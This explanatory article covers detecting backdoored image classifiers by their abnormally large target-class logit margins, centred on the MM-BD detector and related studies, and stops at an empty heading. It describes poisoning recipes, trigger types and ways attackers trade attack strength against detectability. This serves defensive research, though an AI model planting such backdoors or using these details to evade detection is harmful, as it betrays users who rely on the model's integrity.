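# Abnormally large target-class logit margins as a sign of backdoored classifiers

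## Backdoored classifiers, logits and margins

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier, which makes it output a class of the attacker's choosing when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the classifier still works as its owner expects. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks that classify images, although researchers have also backdoored models for speech, text and three-dimensional point clouds.

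Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor, because the test images lack the trigger. Defenders therefore look for other signs, including in the logits, the raw scores from which the model picks its answer. A backdoored model can often give the attacker's class a far larger margin over the other classes than a clean model gives any class. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector based on this margin.

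### Planting a backdoor

An attacker can backdoor a classifier by adding altered examples to its training data, a practice known as poisoning, without touching the model itself. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, has 5,000 training images per class. In one of Wang and colleagues' attacks on it, the attacker takes 500 images from the other classes, replaces a 3 by 3 block of pixels in each (nine of 1,024) with a patch of random noise, labels them all with the attacker's class (say, deer) and adds them to the training set. The developer then trains the model as usual. The images labelled "deer" now include cats, ships and trucks that look nothing like deer and have only the patch in common, so the network learns to treat the patch as evidence for deer.

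The resulting models assigned 99.9% of patched test images to the attacker's class. Their accuracy on unpatched test images was 91.6%, the same to one decimal place as that of models trained on clean data.

Deer is the target class in this example, and any class whose images the attacker wants misclassified is a source class. The 99.9% is the attack success rate, the share of source-class inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The 91.6% is the clean accuracy. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered or added, here about 1%. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) instead measures the poisoning rate within the target class, where the same 500 images would make up about 9%, and calls the share of the whole training set the "effective poisoning rate".

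A poisoning rate of 1% is higher than some attacks need, which makes the defender's task easier. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) looked for the lowest rate at which each attack still worked well. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10, they settled on 0.1%, or roughly 50 images.

Attackers also choose how many source classes to use. An all-to-one attack uses every class except the target as a source class, while a one-to-one attack uses only one. Restricting the source classes is hard because a model trained to classify trucks with a patch as deer tends to classify cats with the patch as deer too. Yang and colleagues call these unintended errors collateral damage and devised a mixed-label attack to prevent them, in which the attacker also adds triggered images of non-source classes to the training set with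 their correct labels, so that the model learns where the trigger should have no effect. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes no labels, poisons only images from the target class, and distorts their ordinary features so that the model relies on the trigger instead.

The patch is only one form of trigger. A one-pixel trigger brightens a single pixel, at the same position in every image, by 75 of the 255 brightness steps. A chessboard trigger brightens every other pixel across the whole image by 3 steps, which is too faint to see. A blended trigger mixes a pattern into the image instead of overwriting it; Wang and colleagues used a 3 by 3 patch at 20% strength. A warping trigger bends the picture slightly and smoothly. For an input-dependent trigger, the attacker trains a second network to generate a different pattern for each image, so that a pattern made for one image does not work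 on another.

### Logits, softmax and the margin

For every input, a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{g_c}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}$$

The margin of a class, for a given input, is its logit minus the largest logit among all the other classes:

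$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes, deer, cat and truck, gives an input logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of deer is 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.936. The margin of deer is 5 − 2 = 3, that of cat is 2 − 5 = −3, and that of truck is 1 − 5 = −4. Barring ties, only the winning class has a positive margin.

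| Logits (deer, cat, truck) | Probability of deer | Margin of deer |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 3 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 8 |
| 20, 2, 1 | 0.99999998 | 18 |
| 40, 2, 1 | 1 − (4 × 10⁻¹⁷) | 38 |

From the second row to the last, the probability rises by less than 0.0005 while the margin rises almost fivefold. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, the probability in the third row rounds to exactly 1, which makes it indistinguishable from the fourth. In principle, the margin can still be recovered from the softmax output, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities. But softmax compresses the top probabilities of all confident answers into a narrow range just below 1, so a detector that has to distinguish very confident answers from abnormally confident ones does better to use the logits.

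Doubling all of a model's logits doubles every margin without changing the predicted classes, so a margin of 38 may be enormous in one network and routine in another. A class's margin can be informative when compared with the margins of other classes in the same model.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), a study of language models, uses "margin" more narrowly to mean the target class's logit minus the logit of the input's original class. This difference is never smaller than the margin defined above, and it is larger whenever a third class has a higher logit than the original class.

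### What the defender has

That study could run a clean model and a poisoned one, each on clean and triggered inputs, and use the four combinations to work out how much of the shift towards the target came from the trigger, the poisoned weights or the two together. Someone who has only downloaded a model cannot make this comparison. The relevant setting for margin-based detection is after training, when the defender can run any input through the finished model but does not know whether it was attacked or what the trigger looks like. The defender also has neither the training set nor a clean model for the same task. As Wang and colleagues point out in *MM-BD*, a defender who had such a clean model could simply use it instead.

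Many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt an existing one, with little or no view of the original training data. For this reason, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors concentrated on finished models, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. A government agency may buy a model without any right to see its training data, and the training set for an older system may be lost.

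Many detectors simplify the problem by assuming that the defender can gather a few correctly labelled clean images of every class, but *MM-BD* does not require any.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Earlier detectors mostly tried to recover the trigger itself. The usual point of comparison dates from 2019. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a trigger is a shortcut: in a backdoored model, a small change is enough to push any image into the target class, whereas pushing images into another class takes a large one. Their method treats each class in turn as the suspected target. It searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that together change an image $x$ into

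$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

The pattern replaces pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. The search minimises the classification error towards the suspected class plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. It adjusts the penalty so that more than 99% of the clean images are still assigned to that class with the pattern applied. This gives the size of the smallest working mask for each class. If one class has a mask far smaller than the rest, the method flags that class as the target.

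In the original tests, the method detected all six backdoored models and flagged none of the matching clean ones. It was slow for models with many classes, taking 5.2 hours on a face recogniser with 1,283 people. In that model, it flagged 23 unaffected classes along with the backdoor's target class.

This approach assumes that the trigger is a patch, as in the formula for $x'$, and that the patch is small and works on images from all other classes. Detectors that assume a particular mechanism do well when the attacker uses it but can fail badly otherwise. Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10 by detection accuracy, which for backdoored models means the share that a detector flags with the right target class. Against all-to-one attacks, Neural Cleanse detected 96.7% of models with a patch trigger but 36.7% of those with a one-pixel trigger. PT-RED, which looks for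 a small pattern added to the image, detected 96.7% of models with a chessboard pattern but 13.3% of those with a patch.

The 2025 retest by Yang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *MM-BD*, supports the general point but does not reproduce every number. Neural Cleanse again did well on patches (90%) and poorly on warping triggers (26%), which alter the whole of each photograph in a different way, so no fixed patch can imitate them. PT-RED caught none of the patch attacks. But this time Neural Cleanse caught every one-pixel attack, and in both studies it caught every all-to-one chessboard attack, even though a chessboard pattern does not resemble a small patch. A detector that makes a wrong assumption about the trigger is therefore unreliable, but it does not always fail, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether it will.

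Trigger reconstruction is not obsolete. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method in their programme's competitive rounds, although it requires a lot of computation. They also found that models can learn exploitable shortcuts from clean data without any attacker, which complicates any search for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach.

### Triggered inputs and reachable margins

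Reading margins instead of reconstructing triggers removes the need to guess the trigger's form. It also invites a confusion between two claims. One is that real triggered inputs, such as the patched cats and trucks, have unusually large margins. The other is that, of all the classes, the target class has the largest margin that any input whatever can reach. "Any input" here means every permitted combination of pixel values, including images that look like static and that nobody would ever photograph. In symbols, with $t$ as the target class, Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect that for every other class $c$

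$$\max_x m_t(x) \gg \max_x m_c(x)$$

Triggered images can have larger margins than clean images without the target class having the largest maximum margin over all possible inputs, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the target class is deer, and patched images reach a margin of 12 while clean images reach 10. Deer's maximum margin is then at least 12, but if some odd arrangement of pixels gives truck a margin of 70 and no input gives deer more than 40, truck has the larger maximum. Now suppose some input gives deer a margin of 90 and no input gives any other class more than 40, but the patched photographs have a margin of only 9. Deer then has the largest maximum margin, even though the margins of the triggered images are ordinary.

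The evidence on real triggered inputs is mixed. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 with a patch and compared softmax probabilities on training images. At an attack success rate of 85%, the average was 0.95 for poisoned images and 0.92 for clean ones, a small difference on the compressed scale of probabilities. In *CBPF*, Xia, Hong and Wang (2024) hypothesised that poisoned images show a wide gap between the model's two highest outputs, and they used that gap to pick poisoned images out of a training set. After about five passes through the data, they treated only the 3% of images with the widest gaps as poisoned, although the attacker had poisoned 7% or 10% of the set. By contrast, *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) reported that a language model that judges film reviews was less confident on triggered reviews than on clean ones.

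A detector that works without data has no triggered inputs to measure, so it relies only on the inequality, and the input that maximises the margin need not resemble the attacker's trigger. In one face recogniser examined in *Neural Cleanse*, the smallest mask that worked as a trigger was less than a tenth the size of the real one and lay in a different part of the image. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) also built working substitutes for a trigger from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause a misclassification. A very large reachable margin may therefore identify the target class without showing the defender what the trigger is.

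The inequality describes how trained networks are expected to behave. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this behavior to overfitting on a pattern that recurs across the poisoned images. The inequality can fail if the backdoor gives the target class only a modest maximum margin, or if a class that isn't a backdoor target has a very large one.

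## Why learning a trigger inflates the target-class margin

A working trigger has to outweigh everything else in an image. Wang and colleagues attribute the large margin to the trigger being the same in every poisoned image, while ordinary features vary. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, and even one bird looks different from another angle or in another light. A network can learn the constant trigger from few examples, and the repetition leads it to overfit to the trigger. Neurons that favour the target class then respond abnormally strongly to the trigger, which widens the margin by raising the target logit. The margin widens further because the logits of the other classes fall.

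Here, overfitting means that the network gives the trigger far more weight than it gives any ordinary feature. The term usually means learning quirks of the training data that don't apply to new data, but a trigger works on new images too.

### How training pushes the logits

The arithmetic of training shows why boosting and suppression come together. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. For a training image with label $y$, the slope of this loss $L$ with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

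$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Training moves each logit against its slope. Suppose a cat with a patch carries the label "deer", and the model currently gives it probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for deer and 0.05 for truck. Training then pushes the deer logit up with a strength of 0.95, the cat logit down with 0.90 and the truck logit down with 0.05. The pushes always add up to zero, so any upward push on the target comes with an equal downward push spread over the other classes.

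The pushes change the weights for everything in the image, including the cat's ears and fur. But thousands of clean cat images push the weights for ears and fur back towards "cat". No clean image contains the patch, so nothing pushes back on the patch's weights, and hundreds of poisoned images push them the same way. The push weakens as the model's confidence grows but never quite reaches zero, so further training can keep widening the gap.

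*Poison as a Cure* (2019) analysed a simplified version of this process with two classes and a linear model. The attacker plants a signal in one input coordinate of negative samples and relabels them as positive. A classifier trained on clean data still classifies most of these samples as negative, so fitting them requires different weights. The paper also says that in deep networks, neurons for the planted feature have larger weights than those for clean features, but it attributes this to other studies without naming them.

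Repetition of the trigger may matter less than the absence of clean data that counteract it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can, with high probability, plant a fully effective backdoor in a regularised linear model. If the sample lies along a direction that the clean data don't use, the poisoned model treats clean inputs exactly as a clean model would. This result doesn't establish that the target class has the largest reachable margin.

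Wang and colleagues argue that the idea of a constant pattern also covers input-dependent triggers, because triggers whose pixels differ from image to image still resemble each other in the network's internal representation. Later work on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, supports this. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in internal activity between triggered and clean versions of the same images to get one "trigger direction" per model. Removing that direction from the weights of 33 backdoored models cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method worked even on warping triggers and failed only on a blended trigger in models trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

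### Mapping the margin in two dimensions

A photograph has too many pixels to chart the margin over all possible images, so Wang and colleagues built a toy problem in which each input is a point on a plane. It has three classes with 500 training points each, and each class consists of many overlapping clusters to imitate the variety of ordinary features. They poisoned one training set with 10 points and another with 100, with class 3 as the target in both, and trained a small network with three hidden layers on each set.

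Both networks classified about 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. In plots of each class's margin over the plane, class 3 had an abnormally high peak in both networks, and the peak stood out more with 100 poisoned points.

The experiment covers the whole input space, so no search could have missed a higher peak for another class. It also suggests a tradeoff for the attacker, since ten times as much poison raised attack success by seven percentage points but made the peak more conspicuous. However, the experiment used only one network per poisoning level, and its inputs are points on a plane, which cannot represent a patch added to an image. It therefore shows little about how a trigger overrides the other features of a photograph.

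### Suppression in a model with a one-pixel trigger

Wang and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, one clean and one backdoored with a one-pixel trigger that makes it classify images from a single source class as "deer". In each model, they searched for the input with the highest deer logit. They deliberately ignored the other logits in this search, although their detector normally maximises the margin.

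The backdoor raised the deer logit and left the other logits well below their levels in the clean model, even though the search had done nothing to lower them. This suppression reached classes whose images the attacker had never relabelled, since the attack had only one source class. Wang and colleagues consider suppression the more important effect, because the boost alone may be too small to make a class stand out. The comparison involves only one target class and one pair of models, so it doesn't establish how common the effect is.

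Class size cannot account for the large target-class margin in a model trained on a poisoned set with exactly 4,000 images in every class. Poisoning adds images to the target class, and a network can become overconfident about a class simply because it has more examples, so the set was balanced to rule this out. The target class still stood out, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no backdoor).

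A further test reduced overfitting through differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. Wang and colleagues trained five models this way on a CIFAR-10 set poisoned with the patch attack. The margins of all classes shrank considerably, as expected under the overfitting account, but the target class remained an outlier in all five models. Their explanation is that a trigger cannot override a picture's other features unless the network overfits to it to some degree. Clean accuracy was 58%, compared with about 92% under ordinary training, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. More noise would have weakened the attack severely.

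### A derivation for linear models

Wang and colleagues show that the trigger must shift a linear model's logits by at least a certain amount. The logit of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the input's values, $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. Suppose the trained model classifies every training image, clean or poisoned, with a margin of at least $\tau$.

Take a clean image $x_s$ from source class $s$. Its own class leads the target class $t$ by at least $\tau$:

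$$w_s \cdot x_s - w_t \cdot x_s \geq \tau$$

The attacker adds a trigger $v$ to this image and labels the result $t$. The model fits this poisoned image too, so now the target leads by at least $\tau$:

$$w_t \cdot (x_s + v) - w_s \cdot (x_s + v) \geq \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains $x_s$ and leaves

$$w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger must overcome the source class's logit lead of at least $\tau$ and give the target class a lead of at least $\tau$, so it must shift the difference between the two logits by at least $2\tau$.

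The table gives an example with $\tau = 4$, in which the trigger adds 5 to the deer logit and subtracts 3 from the cat logit.

| Input | Deer logit | Cat logit | Deer minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Cat with trigger | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Trigger alone | 5 | −3 | 8 |
| Clean deer | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deer with trigger | 11 | −1 | 12 |

The triggered cat has a margin of only 4, no larger than an ordinary deer's, because half of the trigger's effect cancels the cat's features. An input with the trigger but no cat features has the full margin of 8. Real triggered images can therefore have ordinary margins even when the target class's maximum margin is large, because the search for that maximum includes inputs without cat features.

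It can also add deer features. By the same arithmetic, a deer with the trigger has a gap of at least $3\tau$, or 12 here. Yang and colleagues use this when they split the target class's weights into an ordinary part and a trigger part. Both parts can contribute to the target class's logit, while every other class's logit depends only on that class's ordinary features.

The factor of two comes from assuming that clean and poisoned images have the same minimum margin. If the source class leads by $a$ on the clean image and the target class leads by $b$ on the poisoned one, the trigger shifts the gap by exactly $a + b$. A trigger that barely works, with $b$ close to zero, must still shift the gap by at least $a$. The derivation does not include the number of poisoned images, but that number may affect $b$. With few of them, the model may fit the poisoned images less confidently, so $b$ is smaller.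 Yang and colleagues warn that a low poisoning rate can leave the trigger's signal too weak to make the target class an outlier, even when the attack works well.

### Limits of the derivation

The result falls short of proving that the target class has the largest maximum margin, even for linear models.

The derivation bounds only the target's lead over the source class, but the margin is the target's lead over its strongest rival, which may be another class. In an all-to-one attack, every other class is a source class, so the bound holds for each of them and therefore for the margin. In a one-to-one attack, the margin can be far below the bound. Suppose the clean cat in the table has a truck logit of −10, and the trigger adds 13 to it. The triggered cat then has logits of 7 for deer, 3 for cat and 3 for truck, so deer still has a margin of 4. The trigger alone has logits of 5 for deer, −3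 for cat and 13 for truck, so the model classifies it as a truck and the margin of deer is −8, even though every assumption of the derivation holds.

A mixed-label attack makes the bound even less useful for non-source classes, because it trains the model not to classify trucks with the trigger as deer.

The trigger alone may also not be a permitted input, because pixel values cannot fall below zero and a trigger that darkens pixels needs an image to darken. The derivation also fits patches poorly. A patch replaces pixels, so the change it makes depends on the original image, and there is no single $v$ to add to every image. Many models also add a constant to each logit. These constants cancel in the derivation, so $2\tau$ still bounds how far the trigger shifts the gap, but the gap for the trigger alone could be smaller.

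In the basic scenario, the attacker has no access to the original training images and poisons other images instead. The clean version of a poisoned image may therefore never appear in the training set, so the derivation has to assume that the model would still classify it with a margin of at least $\tau$.

Both $2\tau$ and $\tau$ are minimums. The derivation guarantees the target class a larger lead over the source class than it guarantees any class on clean images, but it doesn't limit how large other classes' margins can be. If trucks have very distinctive features, some input may give "truck" a margin of $10\tau$. Yang and colleagues identify such classes as a cause of both missed backdoors and false alarms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, in which a class's ordinary features are so uniform that they act as an "intrinsic" backdoor that no attacker planted. They call distinguishing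 intrinsic backdoors from planted ones an open problem.

### Measurements on triggered images

Although real image classifiers are not linear, their last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features, so part of the argument can be checked directly. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on the same two effects: a trigger abnormally raises the target logit and strongly suppresses the others. The paper plots the target logit against the highest other logit for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from outside the target class. A class other than the target usually had the highest logit without the trigger, but the model assigned all 2,000 images to the target class once the trigger was added.

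The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* reports a typical lead of about 6 to 8 logits on clean images, so a successful trigger typically has to shift the gap by at least that much. It also reports that the trigger changed the features entering the last layer almost exactly in the direction that favours the target class over its strongest rival, so the gain in margin was close to the most that a change of that size could produce. The network had evidently learned to turn the trigger into target-class margin very efficiently.

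The supplement also reports that, for most images, a weakened version of the trigger's internal effect is enough to reach the decision boundary. This mostly restates that the attack works, because any trigger that moves an image across the boundary must reach it before full strength. It would be more informative to know how far below full strength this happens. In the example with $\tau = 4$, the triggered cat reaches the boundary at half strength.

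Yang, Xu and colleagues also changed the margin directly by retraining a model with a patch backdoor on a few clean images, requiring the target logit to trail the highest other logit by a set amount on images from other classes. The attack success rate was 92.7% after ordinary retraining and fell to 69.6% with a required gap of 1 logit, 42.8% with 2, 36.0% with 5 and 4.8% with 10. This fits the idea that the trigger adds a limited amount to the target class's margin, so it fails when another class has a large enough lead. However, the retraining also reduced the trigger's effect on the internal features, and a different penalty that did not single out the target class lowered the rate to 9.8%.

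Other researchers have measured how hard it is to change the model's answer. Yin, Wang and colleagues trained six models on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack (*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). They altered training images in small steps, each chosen to make the current answer less likely, and counted the steps until the answer changed. In all six models, triggered images generally took more steps than clean ones, and the difference was larger for the stronger attacks. *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (2024) had already reported that poisoned samples withstand perturbation better than clean ones.

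Either a large margin or one that shrinks slowly would explain this. An image with a margin of 12 that loses 2 per step takes as many steps to change class as one with a margin of 6 that loses 1. However, some triggered images changed class after only a few steps, and the typical number of steps differed between attacks, so Yin and colleagues could not separate poisoned images from clean ones with one fixed cutoff.

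In each of the six models, at least 40% of the triggered images changed back to their true class. The cat's features were evidently still present in the network but outweighed by the trigger, as in the linear example. Karayalçin and colleagues found the same tendency in vision transformers, where 20% to 50% of triggered images returned to their original class. In the later layers, the alterations consistently pointed against the trigger direction, which suggests the extra steps go into undoing the trigger's internal effect. Some of this opposition is unavoidable near the output, where anything that lowers the target logit will tend to oppose a direction that raises it.

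None of these experiments compares the highest margin that each class can reach.

### A trigger that barely raises activations

The chessboard trigger is a problem for part of the overfitting account. If the boost comes from a few neurons with abnormally large activations, capping those activations should disable the trigger. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 models, using 20 clean images per class to find the lowest cap for each neuron that preserved accuracy. In the all-to-one attacks, the patch and chessboard triggers both had a 99.9% success rate before capping. Capping reduced the patch's rate to 1.8% but the chessboard's only to 99.5%.

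To find out why, Wang and colleagues recomputed the caps from triggered images. With the patch, the caps for some neurons were far higher than for clean images, while with the chessboard they were almost the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the chessboard pattern is too faint to excite any neuron strongly, so the network learns to respond with small changes in many neurons.

Small changes in many features can add up to a large margin. If each unit of activation adds 0.3 logits to the target's lead, raising 500 features by 0.05 units each adds 7.5 logits, the same as raising 5 features by 5 units each. Wang and colleagues capped activations in only three layers near the input, so larger activations may have appeared deeper in the network.

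The maximum-margin detector still caught 87% of one-to-one and 90% of all-to-one chessboard attacks on CIFAR-10, though only 6 of 10 on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the detector's search isn't limited to faint patterns. The attacker's chessboard brightens pixels by 3 steps out of 255, but a permitted input can contain the same pattern at full contrast, 85 times as strong. In a linear model, a trigger that shifts the gap by 8 logits at its original strength would shift it by 680 at full contrast. A deep network's response is unlikely to stay linear over that range, but even a small part of the increase could make the target class stand out.

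## Searching for each class's largest margin without data

To find out how large a margin each class can reach, MM-BD constructs inputs that push the margin as high as possible. This requires the model's weights and the range of permitted inputs, but no photographs. For each class $c$, the detector estimates the maximum margin

$$r_c = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} m_c(x)$$

where $m_c(x)$ is the margin of class $c$ for input $x$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels, so an input is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The search produces one number per class, and a separate outlier test then decides whether the largest is abnormal.

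### Climbing from random noise

Wang and colleagues use gradient ascent, which changes an image in small steps to increase the margin. The gradient of the margin gives, for each of the image's 3,072 values, how fast the margin would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

A search for "deer" starts from an image of random pixel values. Suppose the model gives this image logits of 0.5 for deer, 1.5 for cat and 1.0 for truck, so the margin of deer is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The first step changes the image in the direction that raises the deer logit fastest relative to the cat logit. Once the cat logit drops below the truck logit, the steps raise the deer logit relative to the truck logit instead.

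If a step takes an input value outside the permitted range, the search sets it back to the nearest limit. For example, if the upper limit is 1 and a step moves a value from 0.98 to 1.03, the search sets it to 1. This is called projection. Without it, the margin might have no maximum. In a linear model, for instance, doubling every value of an input doubles its margin.

The search stops when a step changes the margin by less than 10⁻⁵ of its value, which is 0.0005 for a margin of 50. MM-BD runs the search 30 times per class, each time from new random static, and keeps the largest margin.

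```
for each class c:
    best[c] = -infinity
    repeat 30 times:
        x = image with every value random in [0, 1]
        m = margin(c, x)
        repeat:
            x = x + step_size * gradient of margin(c, x)
            x = clip(x, 0, 1)
            m_old = m
            m = margin(c, x)
        until |m - m_old| < 0.00001 * |m_old|
        best[c] = max(best[c], m)
return best
```

Attackers use nearly the same procedure to make adversarial examples, but they start from a real photograph and have to stay close to it, whereas MM-BD can search anywhere in the permitted range.

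### Why the search maximises the margin

The search maximizes a class's margin rather than its logit alone because a high logit means little by itself. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a search for a high logit can end at an image that raises the logits of several classes together.

Wang and colleagues saw this in a clean model trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. When they maximised the logit for "plunger", the logit for "drumstick" rose to a similar level, possibly because the two objects look alike. The resulting image therefore had only a small margin for plunger.

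Small margins can cause false alarms when many classes have such a neighbour. Suppose the search raises the plunger logit to 30 and the drumstick logit to 28, a margin of 2, and most other classes end up with similar margins. A class without a close neighbour might reach 30 while its next-highest logit stays at 10. Its margin of 20 would look like a sign of a backdoor, although the class is merely distinctive. Maximising the margin directly steers the search towards features that plungers do not share with drumsticks. The plunger logit might then reach only 27, but with drumstick down at 9 the margin would be 18. In the real model, this change gave most classes fairly large margins, so the distinctive classes no longer stood out as much.

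A detector could compare each class's highest logit instead of its largest margin, but it would then miss the suppression of the other classes. Yang and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, adding to each a penalty that uses ten clean images per class. Both versions wrongly flagged clean models in 4% of runs and caught every ordinary one-to-one attack with a one-pixel trigger. When the attacker used mixed labels with the same trigger, the margin version found the target class in 94% of runs and the logit version in 46%. Because the penalty uses clean images, these results don't test the data-free search, but they do isolate the effect of using margins rather than logits.

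Maximising the softmax probability would work even worse, because the probability barely rises once the model is confident. In a two-class model, the stopping rule would end the search at a margin of about 11.5, whether the class could reach 15 or 150.

### Local maxima

The margin of a deep network can have many local maxima, and gradient ascent usually ends at one near its starting point, though a higher one may exist elsewhere. Using 30 starts improves the odds of finding the highest. If one start in ten leads to it, the chance that all 30 miss it is about 4%. If only one in fifty does, the chance is about 55%.

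The search can underestimate a class's maximum margin but never overestimate it, because the margin it reports comes from an actual input. If deer is the target class and its maximum margin is 90, but every search for deer stops at 45 while the other classes reach 40, the detector will probably miss the backdoor. In a clean model, the search could cause a false alarm if it gets close to the maximum for one class but stops well short of equally high maximums for the others.

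Wang and colleagues say that the number of starts and the stopping threshold are not critical to detection accuracy. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that chance can still affect the verdict on an individual model. They ran MM-BD with its default settings five times on each of ten clean CIFAR-10 models, using different random starts, and it judged the model clean in 86% of the 50 runs. If all five runs had agreed for every model, the rate would be a multiple of 10%, so at least one model must have received different verdicts in different runs.

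### The convergence claim

Wang and colleagues state that gradient ascent is guaranteed to converge from any random start. They cite a theorem in Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014), but the theorem does not cover deep networks.

It concerns the minimisation of a convex function, one shaped like a bowl, over a bounded convex set of inputs. If $f$ is the function, $x^*$ its lowest point and $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ the points that the search visits, then with a suitable step size

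$$f\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s\right) - f(x^*) \leq \frac{RL}{\sqrt{t}}$$

Here $R$ is the radius of a ball around the starting point that contains every permitted input, and $L$ is an upper bound on the steepness of $f$. Maximising the margin is the same as minimising its negative, so the theorem applies if the margin is concave (dome-shaped).

For a linear classifier, the margin is concave because it is a linear function minus the largest of several other linear functions. A deep network's margin may not be. A continuous, bounded function on a convex set need not be concave, so concavity does not follow from Wang and colleagues' point that the permitted images form a convex set on which the logits are continuous and therefore bounded. They also argue that the logit function is concave within certain small regions, but even if it is, a random starting point may lie outside all of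 them.

If the theorem applied, MM-BD would need only one start instead of 30, because every start would approach the global optimum's value. The theorem also describes the average of all the points visited, while MM-BD uses the margin at a single point.

Even for a linear model, the guarantee is loose. Suppose a one-pixel trigger, which changes three of the 3,072 values by 75/255 each, shifts the margin by 8 logits. The steepness $L$ is then at least about 16, and $R$ is about 42 for a typical random start. Guaranteeing a result within one logit of the maximum would take more than 400,000 steps. This bound covers the worst case, so a real search may need far fewer.

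If the function is smooth and the steps are small enough, the margin keeps rising but cannot exceed its maximum, so the improvements eventually become negligible. The search may then have reached a local maximum or only a flat stretch. Experiments are needed to tell whether the values it finds are good enough to expose a backdoor.

### Images that do not resemble the trigger

The image with the largest margin need not resemble the trigger. In a linear model with two classes, for example, that image has every value that favours the target class set to 1 and every value that counts against it set to 0. If the trigger is a 3 by 3 patch, it covers nine pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the rest of the image shows whatever else favours the target class at full strength.

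Deep networks can also treat several different patterns as the same trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues call these patterns alternative triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026). To find such patterns, they computed each model's trigger direction, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for vision transformers. They then altered clean images to make the model predict the target class while moving its internal features in that direction, changing each pixel value by at most 32 of 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 models of one common design, this succeeded on 99.8% of images when the original trigger was a patch and on 92.4% when it was input-dependent.

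These alternative triggers often kept working after the original stopped. After one repair method, the original triggers succeeded only 7% to 10% of the time, about chance level, but newly made alternatives still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defender can detect a backdoor using any input that activates it, not just the exact trigger. This supports MM-BD's approach, although they did not test a maximum-margin detector, and their own method needs the real trigger to find the trigger direction.

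Their simpler attack is closer to MM-BD's search because it only pushes images towards the target class, without using the trigger direction. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, it succeeded on 98% of images for a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, but on only 22% for an input-dependent backdoor. Abad and colleagues caution that success does not prove the attack used the backdoor. The model may classify an altered cat image as a dog because the image activates the backdoor or because it has picked up features of real dogs. The image that MM-BD finds may likewise combine features of the trigger with intrinsic features, which are the ordinary features the model uses to recognise the class.

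MM-BD's separate search for each class also matters, because a defender who only watched where altered images ended up could overlook the backdoor's target class. When Abad and colleagues altered images to cause any misclassification, the target was among the least common results. Such an attack crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images leads to a class other than the target.

### Inputs made of words

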